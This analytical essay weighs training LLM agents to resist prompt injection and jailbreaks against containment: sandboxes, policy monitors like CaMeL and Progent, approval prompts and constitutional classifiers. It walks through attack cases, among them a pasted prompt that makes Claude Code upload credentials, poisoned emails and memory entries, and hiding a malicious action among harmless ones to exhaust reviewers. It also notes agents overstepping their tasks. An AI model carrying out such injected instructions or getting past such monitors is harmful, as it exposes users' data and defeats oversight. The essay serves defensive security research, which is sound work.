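Plan-then-execute, dual LLM and code-then-execute are design patterns considered for an email and calendar assistant. Suppose an employee asks the assistant to send today's schedule to the boss. With these patterns, a poisoned calendar entry can't change the recipient, but it can still rewrite the schedule. The patterns make the most dangerous actions impossible by restricting what the agent can do for its user, but some harm is still possible within those limits.

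### The employee who pasted the prompt

Anthropic's phishing exercise of February 2026 is probably the most vivid evidence for this view. An employee received an email that looked like ordinary collaboration, asking them to run a prompt, and pasted the prompt into Claude Code. In 24 of 25 runs, Claude Code uploaded the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address.

Injection resistance gave no protection because the instructions came from the user. Anthropic's other model-level defences check whether an action fits what the user wants. The main evidence of that was the prompt, which included the upload, so there was no mismatch to detect. Anthropic remarks that a human contractor given that script would have done the same. It concludes that only the environment could have stopped the theft, through egress controls that block the upload whatever its purpose and file permissions that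 prevent the agent from accessing the credentials.

The exercise is better evidence for those particular controls than for containment in general. CaMeL and Progent both treat the user's request as trusted. Given the pasted prompt, CaMeL's planner could have written the theft into its program, and Progent's policy-writing model could have permitted it. Either system would have needed a standing rule that protects the credentials whatever the user asks for.

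A score of 24 out of 25 also doesn't show that training could never help. Developers could train a model to stop before sending credentials to an unfamiliar address, no matter who asks. The model wouldn't need to detect bad intent to do this. It would sometimes annoy people who have a good reason to send credentials, and a patient attacker might find a wording that gets through.

### What the premises support

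*Systems Problem* argues that model robustness is insufficient on its own and that system-level controls should complement it, but grants that a robust model reduces the burden on other defences. Schneier on Security's *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security* (2025) quotes a press account in which CaMeL "abandons the failed strategy of having AI models police themselves", from which a buyer could easily draw the stronger conclusion that robust models are a waste of money. Anthropic also recommends designing containment first and steering the model second, and it expects the model to compensate where no environmental control is available.

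The premises strongly support designing systems that never rely on robustness alone, but concluding that robustness isn't worth pursuing would require further evidence about how its benefits compare with the resources it takes.

Learned defences have a poor record, so we shouldn't count on a compromise rate of zero, but models can still differ in their rates. Willison's failing grade fits an attacker who can retry freely and needs only one success to cause a disaster. In the office example, a contained compromise costs $550. Cutting the compromise rate from 5% to 1% would prevent 400 compromises a year and save $220,000, even if every compromise were contained.

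The record still affects how much a company should pay. If every attacker were persistent enough to get through eventually, a robust model would prevent few compromises, and most of that saving would disappear. The case against paying for robustness therefore depends on how much of a model's advantage remains against persistent attackers, which is an empirical question.

The policy can be checked, which is a reason to base guarantees on it. But a reduction in risk that nobody can prove still lowers the expected loss, and companies pay for such reductions when they train staff to spot phishing. The guarantee is also limited. The group acknowledges that enforcing a policy correctly doesn't establish that the policy captures what the user meant, and that existing systems typically rely on an unchecked language model to translate ordinary language into a policy. In Progent's tests, attack success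 ranged from 1% to just under 5% depending on which model wrote the policies, so the choice of model still matters when the model helps build the containment.

Robustness also has some value under the operating-system analogy. Companies whose computers isolate every program still choose carefully which programs to install, because a malicious one can misuse whatever access it has.

Tightening a policy eventually stops the agent from doing its job. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) found that this point comes early for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Their planner had to anticipate pop-ups and failed clicks, so its plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with five on AgentDojo. The agent kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models. An attacker could still draw a fake cookie notice and steer the agent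 down a branch that the planner had written for real ones. A policy can't easily forbid this, because what a click does depends on what is on the screen. Foerster and colleagues expect any defence against such steering to be probabilistic, which would leave the designer relying partly on how hard the model is to fool.

Shi and colleagues came close to directly testing what robustness adds by running AgentDojo with various models inside the agent. Three of those models appear below, including Meta-SecAlign-70B, which its developers trained specifically to resist injections.

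| Agent's model | Attack success without Progent | Attack success with Progent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.8% | 0.5% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 4.8% | 0.3% |

A company starting with GPT-4o and no defences would do better to add Progent, which cuts successful attacks 40-fold, than to switch to Meta-SecAlign, which cuts them about eightfold. This supports the advice to spend on containment first. However, switching to Meta-SecAlign with Progent already in place still removes 70% of the attacks that get through. Over 10,000 attempts, that would mean 70 fewer escapes, worth $14 million at the office example's $200,000 per escape.

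The models are old, they differ in more than robustness, and the right-hand column probably reflects two to six successful attacks per model, since AgentDojo has only 629 attack cases. Robustness may also add less than simple multiplication would suggest, because Progent let through about one in 40 of the attacks that worked on GPT-4o but about one in 15 of those that worked on the other two models in the table.

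## The view that a robust model lightens the load on containment

Some developers agree that any guarantee has to come from containment, but still think robustness is worth pursuing. A robust model gives attackers fewer chances to test the containment boundary and leaves staff with fewer compromises to clean up. Robustness lowers *N* × *q* in the loss formula.

### ChatGPT and the customer-service worker

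ChatGPT's defences fit this view. Safety training stops most known attacks, and Safe Url deals with the rest, which OpenAI calls rare cases.

Safe Url exists because opening a web address also sends that address to whoever runs the site. An attacker could get the assistant to load a picture from a link that ends in an employee's home address, then read the home address in the server's logs. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a crawler that builds an index of public web addresses without access to users' conversations. If the exact address the agent is trying to open is in the index, it probably contains nothing private, so the agent may open it. Otherwise the system tells the agent to try another site or shows the user a warning. OpenAI decided against relying on a list of trusted sites, partly because such sites can redirect visitors elsewhere.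 It also worried that a strict list would produce so many false alarms that people would learn to click through them.

Safe Url applies the same test however cleverly an attacker has persuaded the model. But each time it stops an address, it interrupts the user or makes the agent find another way to do the task. A model that ignores the attacker avoids both.

OpenAI compares the agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds and gift cards. Some customers will lie or make threats. The employer sets rules but expects customers to sometimes mislead the worker anyway, so it uses software to cap how much any one customer can get. A careful worker is still worth having. Suppose the cap is $50 and 1,000 customers a month make dishonest claims. A worker who believes 10% of them costs the company up to $5,000 a month, while one who believes 1% costs it up to $500.

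A story that fools one employee may not fool the next, but every copy of a model has the same weaknesses, so a story that fools one copy could work for thousands of customers in a day. A company using an agent to issue refunds would also want to cap the total.

OpenAI doesn't say how many attacks "most" covers, and it can only count the ones it knows about. Some attacks succeed much more often than average. In 2025 outside researchers reported that an email disguised as a follow-up to a restructuring meeting succeeded in half of their tests.

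### Fewer tests of an imperfect boundary

Suppose each compromise has the same independent chance *c* of escaping. One compromise stays inside the boundary with probability 1 − *c*, and *m* compromises all stay inside with probability (1 − *c*)^*m*. The chance of at least one escape is therefore

1 − (1 − *c*)^*m*

In the office example, the weaker model suffers 500 compromises a year and the robust one 50.

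| Escape rate *c* | Chance of an escape with 500 compromises | Chance with 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.3% | 39.5% |
| 0.01% | 4.9% | 0.5% |

For a company that a single escape would ruin, these are the relevant numbers. If its containment is good, reducing compromises tenfold makes ruin about ten times less likely. With mediocre containment, the company still faces a 40% chance of ruin even if it uses the robust model, so it needs better containment whichever model it buys.

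Independence is a generous assumption, though, because software boundaries often fail the same way every time. The `ping` route out of Claude Code, for example, was open to any attacker who thought of it. If engineers are 90% sure that *c* is 0.01% but see a 10% chance that a hidden flaw makes it 10%, the robust model lowers their estimate of the chance of at least one escape only from 14.4% to 10.4%. This is because, if the flaw exists, at least one of 50 compromises will almost certainly lead to an escape.

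In that case robustness mostly delays the first escape. If *c* is 10%, that escape comes after ten compromises on average, which takes about a week with the weaker model and ten weeks with the robust one. The extra nine weeks are valuable if somebody is looking for the flaw.

Work on robustness can help with monitoring. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a model that the company trained with reinforcement learning to attack its browser agent. The attacker drafts an injection, a simulator returns the agent's reasoning and actions, and the attacker revises the draft. The attacker found an email that made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI trains new versions of the agent against the attacks that work, and uses records of those attacks to improve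 its monitoring and system-level safeguards. The company doubts that anyone will ever fully solve prompt injection, so it aims to keep making attacks harder.

### Fewer compromises, almost as many alarms

People who expect a robust model to save staff time usually expect the savings to come from fewer alarms. In an example with invented volumes, a service much larger than the office assistant has agents that take a million harmless actions a day, and its monitor wrongly blocks 0.4% of them. Attackers make 10,000 attempts a day, and the monitor catches every compromise.

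| Per day | *q* = 5% | *q* = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| True alarms | 500 | 50 |
| All alarms | 4,500 | 4,050 |
| Share that are true | 11% | 1.2% |

The robust model prevents nine in ten compromises but removes only one in ten alarms. With *B* harmless actions and a false-alarm rate *f*, the total number of alarms is *B* × *f* + *N* × *q*, and robustness reduces only *N* × *q*, the alarms from compromises. Halving *f* would remove 44% of the alarms.

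The robust model does reduce the hours of work. If staff need a minute to dismiss a false alarm and an hour to trace and clean up after a real one, their daily work falls from about 567 hours to 117. The model saves a lot of clean-up but very little screening. This assumes that staff can tell the two kinds of alarm apart, which gets harder as real attacks become rarer.

### People miss what they rarely see

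In 2005 Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for target objects in a simulated baggage-screening task. They missed 7% of the targets when 50% of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) lists later studies that found the same effect with road hazards, skin lesions and mammograms. One leading explanation is that people who rarely find a target stop searching sooner and become less willing to call a doubtful case a target.

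Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that only about 1% of cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in one sitting and missed 12%. Rarity may not explain the whole gap, because the second reading took place in a laboratory, although radiologists would presumably try harder when they believed the patients were real.

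In the alarm example, the shares of alarms that are real attacks, 11% and 1.2%, are close to two of Wolfe's conditions. If the service's reviewers missed attacks at the same rates, they would overlook 80 of 500 with the weaker model and 15 of 50 with the robust one. Missed attacks would fall about fivefold, rather than the tenfold expected from the compromise rate alone. The rarity of attacks can't cancel the benefit entirely, because the reviewers' miss rate would have to rise tenfold, which is impossible if they already miss more than 10%. But the reviewers would become less valuable, catching one attack per 116 alarms instead of one per 11.

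Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested one of the few remedies that seem to work. They added extra targets to the task and told people afterwards where each one was. This reduced misses, mainly for targets that resembled the added ones. Many countries require something similar in airports, where software adds fake weapons to images of real bags. A security team could plant fake attacks among its alarms, but it would need 450 a day to bring the share of apparent attacks back to 11%, which would return the daily total to the 4,500 alarms it had with the weaker model.

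### What happens when users approve each action

Approving an agent's commands is a different job from screening baggage, and the available figures are much worse. Anthropic reported a 93% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the rate at 97%. A high rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve those too. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them, so they evidently read some requests more closely than others.

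In a controlled study, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a vendor, which replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers stopped it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers may have cared less than usual because the code wasn't theirs, and Anthropic published the result in support of a product that replaces human approval. Even after a large correction for these factors, testers would still have approved most of the dangerous commands.

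People don't do much better when they set the rules themselves. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants wrote policies before the agent started. Of their 140 rules, 114 only told the agent to ask later. The agents took 148 actions that overstepped the task, and users had approved 133 of them when asked.

If attention runs out like this, asking more often can make a system less safe. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who judges the first 25 requests perfectly, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further request, down to 20%. Sending the reviewer all 125 actions in the test set let 57% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 42% when only 64% of the actions were sent. An attacker could exploit this fatigue by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. With 50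 harmless actions, this worked 40% of the time against a system that escalated most routine actions, and never against one that escalated about a quarter. Turan assumed the shape of the fatigue curve rather than measuring it, so the exact percentages mean little, but the testers' decline over a session supports the general pattern.

Companies have drawn similar conclusions. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and Perplexity told a US government consultation that approval fatigue is a core vulnerability, and Microsoft argued that people should review only high-impact or uncertain actions.

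### Cutting the false alarms instead

Containment can remove many permission prompts by itself. When Anthropic put Claude Code in a sandbox that allows writing only inside the project and blocks the network by default, prompts fell by 84%. The sandbox limited what actions could damage, so users no longer had to approve harmless ones one by one. Making the model more robust without adding the sandbox would have left nearly all of those prompts in place.

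Anthropic's auto mode uses a classifier to decide the remaining approvals. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or anything it has read. The agent therefore can't argue for a bad action, and hidden text in a web page can't reach the classifier directly. A fast first stage flags anything suspicious, and a slower second stage reasons about the flagged actions.

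| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreach missed | Synthetic data theft missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The first column comes from 10,000 actions by Anthropic staff, and the last from 1,000 generated attempts. The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true figure could easily be half or double that. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. In the later study with the hired testers, auto mode stopped 89% of the dangerous commands.

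Results can be far worse on tasks chosen to be ambiguous. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an outside test in which auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised and blocked 20% of the acceptable ones. If it blocked 20% of harmless actions, the service with a million of them a day would face about 200,000 false alarms daily.

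When auto mode blocks an action, Claude gets the reason and usually finds another way. The program prompts the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. The 4,000 daily false alarms in the example would then mostly take up computing time rather than reviewers' time, so the argument that a robust model spares reviewers would be much weaker.

A better argument for the robust model is that it lets a company run a less sensitive monitor. Suppose the service uses the weaker model and only the first stage. It gets 85,000 false alarms a day and, at the rate for data theft, misses nine of the 500 compromises. If it switches to the robust model and uses both stages, false alarms drop to 4,000 and it misses about three of 50. Robustness barely reduced false alarms when the monitor stayed the same, but it can allow a change of monitor that removes 95% of them and still leaves the service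 safer than before.

Tests from July 2026 give some idea of how far a robust model can reduce the number of attacks a checker has to stop. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 injection scenarios ten times each, using attacks the testers had optimised against an older Claude model. Without a checker, 19% of the attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with an average of 0.09% against three Claude models. Adding OpenAI's automatic reviewer lowered the GPT-5.6 Sol rate to 5.8%, and with auto mode no attack succeeded against the Claude models. For every 10,000 such attacks, a checker would have had to deal with about 1,900 compromises of GPT-5.6 Sol and nine of the Claude models. Nobody tuned the attacks against the models tested, so a determined attacker would probably have done better against all of them.

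### Robustness on a narrower task

While a robust model can make containment easier, Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026), a group mostly from NVIDIA, argue in *Architecting Secure AI Agents* that a well-designed system also reduces what the model has to be robust against.

Xiang and colleagues start from a weakness of designs like CaMeL, which fix the plan before the agent reads anything. Suppose a user asks for a chart of last week's sales, and the billing service reports that the web address in the plan no longer works. A useful agent looks up the new address and changes its plan, but then text from outside can influence what it does. A fixed rule can't easily distinguish an address that serves the user's task from one that belongs to an attacker. Xiang and colleagues conclude that some security decisions need a language model's judgement.

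They would have software turn the proposed change into a short structured record, such as "replace the old billing address with this one and update the code that reads the reply". The judging model would receive only this record and the state of the task, not the page the agent read, and could only approve or reject the change. They criticise Progent for passing unrestricted text from outside to the model that updates its policy.

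Another proposal separates noticing an instruction from obeying it. The agent's model repeats every instruction it is about to follow, and software traces each one to its source. If the instruction came from the user, the agent carries it out. If it came from an email, the system can block it or ask the user. The model no longer has to decide whose instructions to follow, which is what injection training usually tries to teach.

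This is a reason to concentrate spending on robustness in one place. A company could train or buy a small judge that is very hard to fool about proposed changes of plan, and worry less about how the main model handles every email it reads. Xiang and colleagues think researchers will find this narrower problem easier, which seems plausible, but their position paper includes no experiments. An attacker may still control a value inside the record, such as a convincing web address. Existing benchmarks would provide little evidence either way, since only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan or policy.

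They also accept that some cases will fool any judge. A software package can be both relevant to the task and malicious, and a person following instructions from the internet might install it too. They would send such cases to a human, so it matters that the human doesn't also receive thousands of others.

### Safer models and looser permissions

All these savings assume that the company doesn't respond to a more robust model by giving the agent more permissions. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers had largely cancelled out the benefits of safer cars by driving more dangerously. Economists call this risk compensation, and something similar could happen with agents.

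Anthropic's own account is the most direct evidence. The company writes that it now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused outright to do a year earlier. It says that training and safeguards have made failures less likely, but that the damage a failure could do keeps growing. Claude also became more useful over that year, which gave the company another reason to widen its access. Individual users seem to behave similarly. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that software practitioners adjusted how closely they watched an agent based on how much they trusted it, the risk, the importance of the task and the time they had. Experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often, so they are still watching it.

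People may also loosen permissions because the prompts annoy them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of them, which the paper explains by noting that users would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. If annoyance is the main cause, a more robust model won't make people much more reckless, and a monitor that prompts them less often might make them less so. None of this work compares permissions before and after a change in robustness alone, so nobody knows how much people loosen permissions because a model is more robust.

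A robust model can be worth having even when full compensation cancels its reduction in losses. Suppose the office company could give its assistant wider access, which would save $300,000 of work a year but make every loss ten times larger. With perfect containment and the weaker model, expected losses would rise from $275,000 to $2.75 million, so the company would keep access narrow. With the robust model, they would rise from $27,500 to $275,000, so it would widen access. Its expected losses would then be the same as with the weaker model and narrow access, and a security team looking only at losses would conclude that the robust model had achieved nothing. But the company would also save $300,000 of work a year, which is more than the $247,500 in losses it would have avoided by keeping access narrow. Anthropic similarly reports that business customers who adopted auto mode produce about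 25% more code submissions, although teams that adopt such tools early may differ in other ways.

This reply works best when the company bears its own losses. If half of them fall on suppliers whose confidential messages are in the mailbox, the suppliers are no safer than they were with the weaker model, and they get none of the $300,000. The company might also widen access when the extra losses exceed the benefit. It would do so for a benefit of only $200,000, because it bears only about $124,000 of the $247,500 in extra losses.

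A reader's reply to the online essay *notes on risk compensation* adds that the effect matters only where people are holding back for the sake of safety. The reply is about AI development as a whole, but the point also applies to containment. A user who already runs an agent with every check switched off has few precautions left to relax, and so gets nearly the full benefit of a more robust model. A cautious company can lose much more of that benefit by relaxing its checks.

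Widening access also increases the expected loss if a test understates the compromise rate. If the office company widens access because a benchmark put the rate at 0.5%, and attackers who adapt to the new model bring the rate back to 5%, the company's expected loss is $2.75 million a year, ten times what it was before it bought the better model.

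## The view that containment leaves harms for the model to stop

An attacker who takes over a company's assistant can use every permission its job requires, so the assistant can do damage even if the company never widens its access. People who expect model-level robustness to stay valuable in its own right, even with containment, point first to this harm and then to the harmful answers a model can give its own user.

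### What a hijacked assistant can do within its permissions

Suppose an employee asks the assistant to compare quotes from three suppliers, and one supplier's email contains hidden instructions. The assistant might report that this supplier is the cheapest when it isn't, or leave out the clause about late delivery. It only has to read the mail and write a summary, so there is no suspicious action for a reference monitor to block. Narisetty and colleagues point out that checking an agent's actions doesn't stop attacks that only change what the agent writes, and that CaMeL's designers explicitly excluded such attacks from its goals. They expect the gap to grow as people act on more of what agents write.

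If the employee believes the summary and tells the assistant to order, the monitor allows that too, because the order goes to a supplier the employee named and is within the budget.

The attacker could also target the shared folder. The assistant has to be able to correct figures in a sales forecast, and falsifying a figure takes the same operation. If a colleague then plans purchases from the forecast, the error spreads to documents the assistant never touched.

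Some of these changes last. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on ChatGPT's macOS app in which a web page or document planted instructions in the app's long-term memory. From then on, the app sent the user's conversations to the attacker's server. Tighter network controls would have stopped the leak but left the instructions in memory. An attacker could use similar instructions to make an assistant favour one supplier for months.

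This harm is hard to estimate. The office example assumed an average of $500 per contained compromise. The average would be the same if one compromise in 40 led to a $20,000 mistake and the other 39 did no damage. A company that examined 20 compromises would then have a 60% chance of finding no such mistake, and might conclude that *L_in* is close to zero. Benchmarks don't help much, because they usually measure whether the agent carried out a planted action, not how much the action cost. Narisetty and colleagues leave the question of whether an attack that uses only permitted actions can succeed to their next study.

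### Why a policy can't separate a good order from a bad one

A reference monitor decides on the basis of the proposed action *a* and whatever information *h* it has about how the action came about, such as the labels on the data. Its verdict is a function of those two things:

*P*(*a*, *h*) = allow or block

If an honest run and a hijacked run produce the same *a* and *h*, they must get the same verdict. The company wants the order to go to the second supplier if that supplier's quote is the best, but not if its email has hijacked the assistant. Both runs place the same order, and their labels also match because even an honest comparison depends on what the suppliers wrote.

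The monitor could tell the runs apart if it worked out for itself which quote was best. But that takes a language model, and the email that fooled the assistant might fool that model too. Narisetty and colleagues give a simpler example, in which the user asks the agent to read an email and, if it is a meeting request, add the meeting to the calendar. Here, too, a stranger's text has to determine what the agent does. They think the deepest open problem for this kind of defence is working out which of these tasks can be secured at all.

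Stricter rules prevent some of the harm but also prevent useful work. Xiang and colleagues show this with CaMeL's policy for sending money, which requires, among other things, that the recipient come only from the user. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill that arrived by email, the policy blocks the payment because the recipient's details come from the invoice. If the user asks it to pay Joe back for a bouquet from a particular shop, the agent may look up the price online, where a planted instruction can inflate the amount without breaking any rule. Requiring the amount to come from the user as well would stop the inflated payment, but then the user would have to look up the price.

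The re-run of Progent by Narisetty and colleagues shows that a policy's drawbacks can be greater in some cases than in others. Each cell gives the result without Progent, then with it.

| AgentDojo application | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% → 1.9% | 31.9% → 31.9% |
| Slack (team messaging) | 58.3% → 10.8% | 47.5% → 20.8% |
| Workspace (email and calendar) | 0% → 0% | 56.3% → 28.5% |

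In banking, the policy stopped nine attacks in ten without reducing the number of tasks completed. In the workspace tasks, which are the closest to the office assistant's job, the agent lost half its useful work, although no attack had succeeded even without Progent. In one case that Narisetty and colleagues traced, the model read an instruction planted in a calendar entry, ignored it and answered the user's question. The test used a small model and only eight user tasks per application, so a stronger agent might lose much less.

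A model that ignores planted instructions can keep its permissions, so it reduces in-boundary harm without giving up this work. It offers less protection against plain lies, because an email in which a supplier overstates its reliability contains no instruction to ignore. Xiang and colleagues say that in many settings an agent that has spotted an injection probably shouldn't go on using the rest of the document.

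### Undoing the damage, or having someone check

Sceptics can reply that companies have ordinary ways to limit damage done inside the company. For example, staff can use version history to restore an altered spreadsheet if somebody notices the change. But version history can't recall a message that a colleague has already read, or reverse a decision based on a false summary.

In the office example, suppose $200 of the $500 average is damage to files and version history can undo 90% of it. Harm inside the boundary then drops to $320 per compromise. With perfect containment, the robust model would save $166,500 a year instead of $247,500. Version history reduces the value of robustness by about a third here, and would reduce it by much more at a company where most of the harm is to files.

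Human review works best for decisions that are rare and high-stakes. A manager who approves every new supplier contract has time to open the original quotes. Approving the contract based on the assistant's comparison would not help, since the attacker corrupted that comparison. Checking a daily mail summary against the original messages would take about as long as reading the mail.

Software can also check some values without judging the whole task. Xiang and colleagues suggest having a language model write a short program for each step. One such program might accept a company's quarterly revenue only from the right cell of a table and ignore the surrounding text. A similar program could take each supplier's price from the price field of its quote. This would stop the assistant from misreporting the price, but not from inventing a reason to distrust the cheapest supplier.

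These measures all reduce *L_in*, so a company that already has good backups and sensible approval rules should pay less for a robust model. They leave the most harm where the assistant's work is reading, summarising and advising, because restoring a backup does not undo a bad decision.

### When the answer does the damage

Limits on what an agent can reach matter much less against jailbreaks. If an employee gets the model to write a convincing phishing letter, a sandbox can't contain the letter, because the employee can read it and type it out elsewhere.

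Developers have other system-level controls for this besides output filters. They monitor accounts for patterns of misuse across many conversations so that they can ban a user, although usually after the user has already received some answers. Anthropic keeps all traffic to its most capable models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. Vetted access restricts the riskiest capabilities to people whose identity and purpose the developer has checked.

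A small change to the earlier formula gives the value of refusal training behind a filter. Let *m* be the share of harmful answers that the filter misses. Then

harmful answers delivered = *N* × *q* × *m*

Suppose users make 1,000 jailbreak attempts a day on some topic, and the filter misses 2% of harmful answers. Refusal training that cuts *q* from 5% to 0.5% reduces the harmful answers delivered from one a day to one every ten days. Without a filter, the same training would reduce them from 50 a day to five. The training prevents 50 times as many harmful answers on a topic with no filter, assuming the filter still misses 2% of harmful answers after the training.

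A blocked answer does almost no harm, unlike a contained injection. If a perfect filter covered every harmful topic, refusal training would add almost nothing. The case for refusal training therefore depends on how good filters are and how much they leave uncovered.

### Constitutional classifiers

The best-documented filters are Anthropic's, and *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version. Developers write a "constitution", a set of rules about which content is harmful and which is acceptable, and use it to generate many artificial examples. They then train two classifiers on these, one to screen requests and another to screen answers as the model writes them. When a new threat appears, they can change the rules and retrain the classifiers.

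The second classifier judged answers without seeing the questions, which left it open to attacks that made an answer look innocent out of context. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced this design with one that works in stages:

1. While the model writes, a linear probe takes a weighted sum of the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes for each token, and turns the sum into a score for harmfulness. This costs almost nothing because the model has computed those numbers anyway. The score is smoothed over neighbouring tokens, so that one odd word doesn't trigger a block.
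2. If the score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a second classifier, a small language model that reads the question and answer together. About 5.5% of traffic gets this far.
3. The system combines the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the classifier, and blocks the exchange if the result is too high.

During a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, this system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. The first version's developers had reported 0.38%.

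To test robustness, Cunningham and colleagues invited red-teamers to find a single technique that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted a technique as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five questions, with answers at least half as detailed as those of a model without safeguards.

| Filter | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Computing cost, relative to the older design |
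|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100% |
| One classifier reading question and answer | 226,000 | 2 | 150% |
| Two classifiers in stages, no probe | 569,000 | 5 | 28% |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% |

In more than 1,700 hours of trying, nobody found a technique that worked on all eight questions against the last system. The gain in robustness is less certain than the large fall in cost, because at the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up about 3.7 vulnerabilities. With that expected number, chance alone would produce one or none about 12% of the time. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal techniques against the staged system without a probe, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

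Filters can reduce harm even when an attack gets past them, because evading them tends to make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks that disguised the exchange. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of hard science questions fell from 74% to 32% under one and to 49% under the other.

### What refusal training adds behind the filter

Cunningham and colleagues offer one piece of evidence that the model's own robustness adds little. They compared an older filter guarding Claude Sonnet 3.7 with its replacement guarding Claude Opus 4. The difference between models could have made the comparison unfair, but they considered it unimportant because the earlier work had found that the strength of the whole system depends mainly on the strength of the classifier.

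That finding comes from a narrow set of weapons topics, and the comparison varied the filters but did not isolate the effect of refusal training. A direct test would put the same filter around two versions of a model, one trained to refuse and one not, and have equally skilled red-teamers attack both. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that outside evaluators test versions with and without harmlessness training, so the kinds of model versions needed for such a test already exist.

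Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are one model with two sets of safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, whose classifiers pass most flagged cybersecurity requests to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos has looser safeguards for vetted users. In one test with the safeguards off, the model turned known crashes in the Firefox browser into working exploits in 245 of 250 trials. With Fable's safeguards on, the classifiers fired consistently across all the cybersecurity tests and withheld this capability, leaving Fable with roughly the abilities of Opus 4.8.

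Anthropic has a good reason not to train the model to refuse dual-use security work. A security team testing its own network and a criminal attacking someone else's may send the same request. A filter can treat their accounts differently, but a refusal trained into the weights would apply to both. On dual-use topics like this, more refusal training could make the model less useful to the people entitled to use it without adding much protection against everyone else.

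Refusals matter more for harms the filters don't cover. Anthropic's list of what Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers cover includes phishing that delivers malware, but not fraud or social engineering without malware. Separate classifiers cover some of the excluded subjects. If none covers the employee's phishing letter, preventing it depends on the model's refusal, with account monitoring as a backstop.

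The September card also measures refusals without the production filters, using direct requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Anthropic ran the model alone, then with a near-final version of the standing instructions it uses on claude.ai.

| | Harmful requests the model helped with | Harmless requests it refused |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 5.33% | 0% |
| With claude.ai's instructions | 0.47% | 0.34% |

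The standing instructions reduced harmful help by a factor of eleven without changing the weights. They count as model-level protection because they work only if the model has been trained to follow them, but the developer can rewrite them in an afternoon. The test used plain requests, not jailbreaks, and the grading was strict enough to penalise a response that refused to name a drug dose but explained how to inject more safely.

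On its own, the new model did worse than its predecessor, Mythos 5, which helped with 2.91% of the harmful requests. Anthropic writes that the standing instructions and production safeguards helped make up for similar declines in longer conversations. A developer with several safeguards can tolerate a failure in one of them, which is an argument for having refusals as well as filters. But a customer who gets the same model without those instructions and filters gets noticeably weaker protection.

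Outside testers have attacked the complete system. According to the same card, Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and got no working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but in four sessions it got one with the help of a weaker model. 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker extracted useful information for two of 200 questions, both dual-use. Anthropic reported that a bug bounty of over 1,000 hours on the earlier Fable 5 produced no universal jailbreak (one that works on a wide range of harmful requests), but that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test.

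These results are reassuring about the combination, but they don't show how much refusal training contributed, since an attack on the complete system fails whether the model refuses or the classifier blocks the answer. Cunningham and colleagues suggest training models to resist requests to disguise their answers, which would make harmful answers easier for the classifier to detect. That would be a better use of training than teaching the model to recognise the same dangerous topics as the classifier.

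### Fast updates and blocked customers

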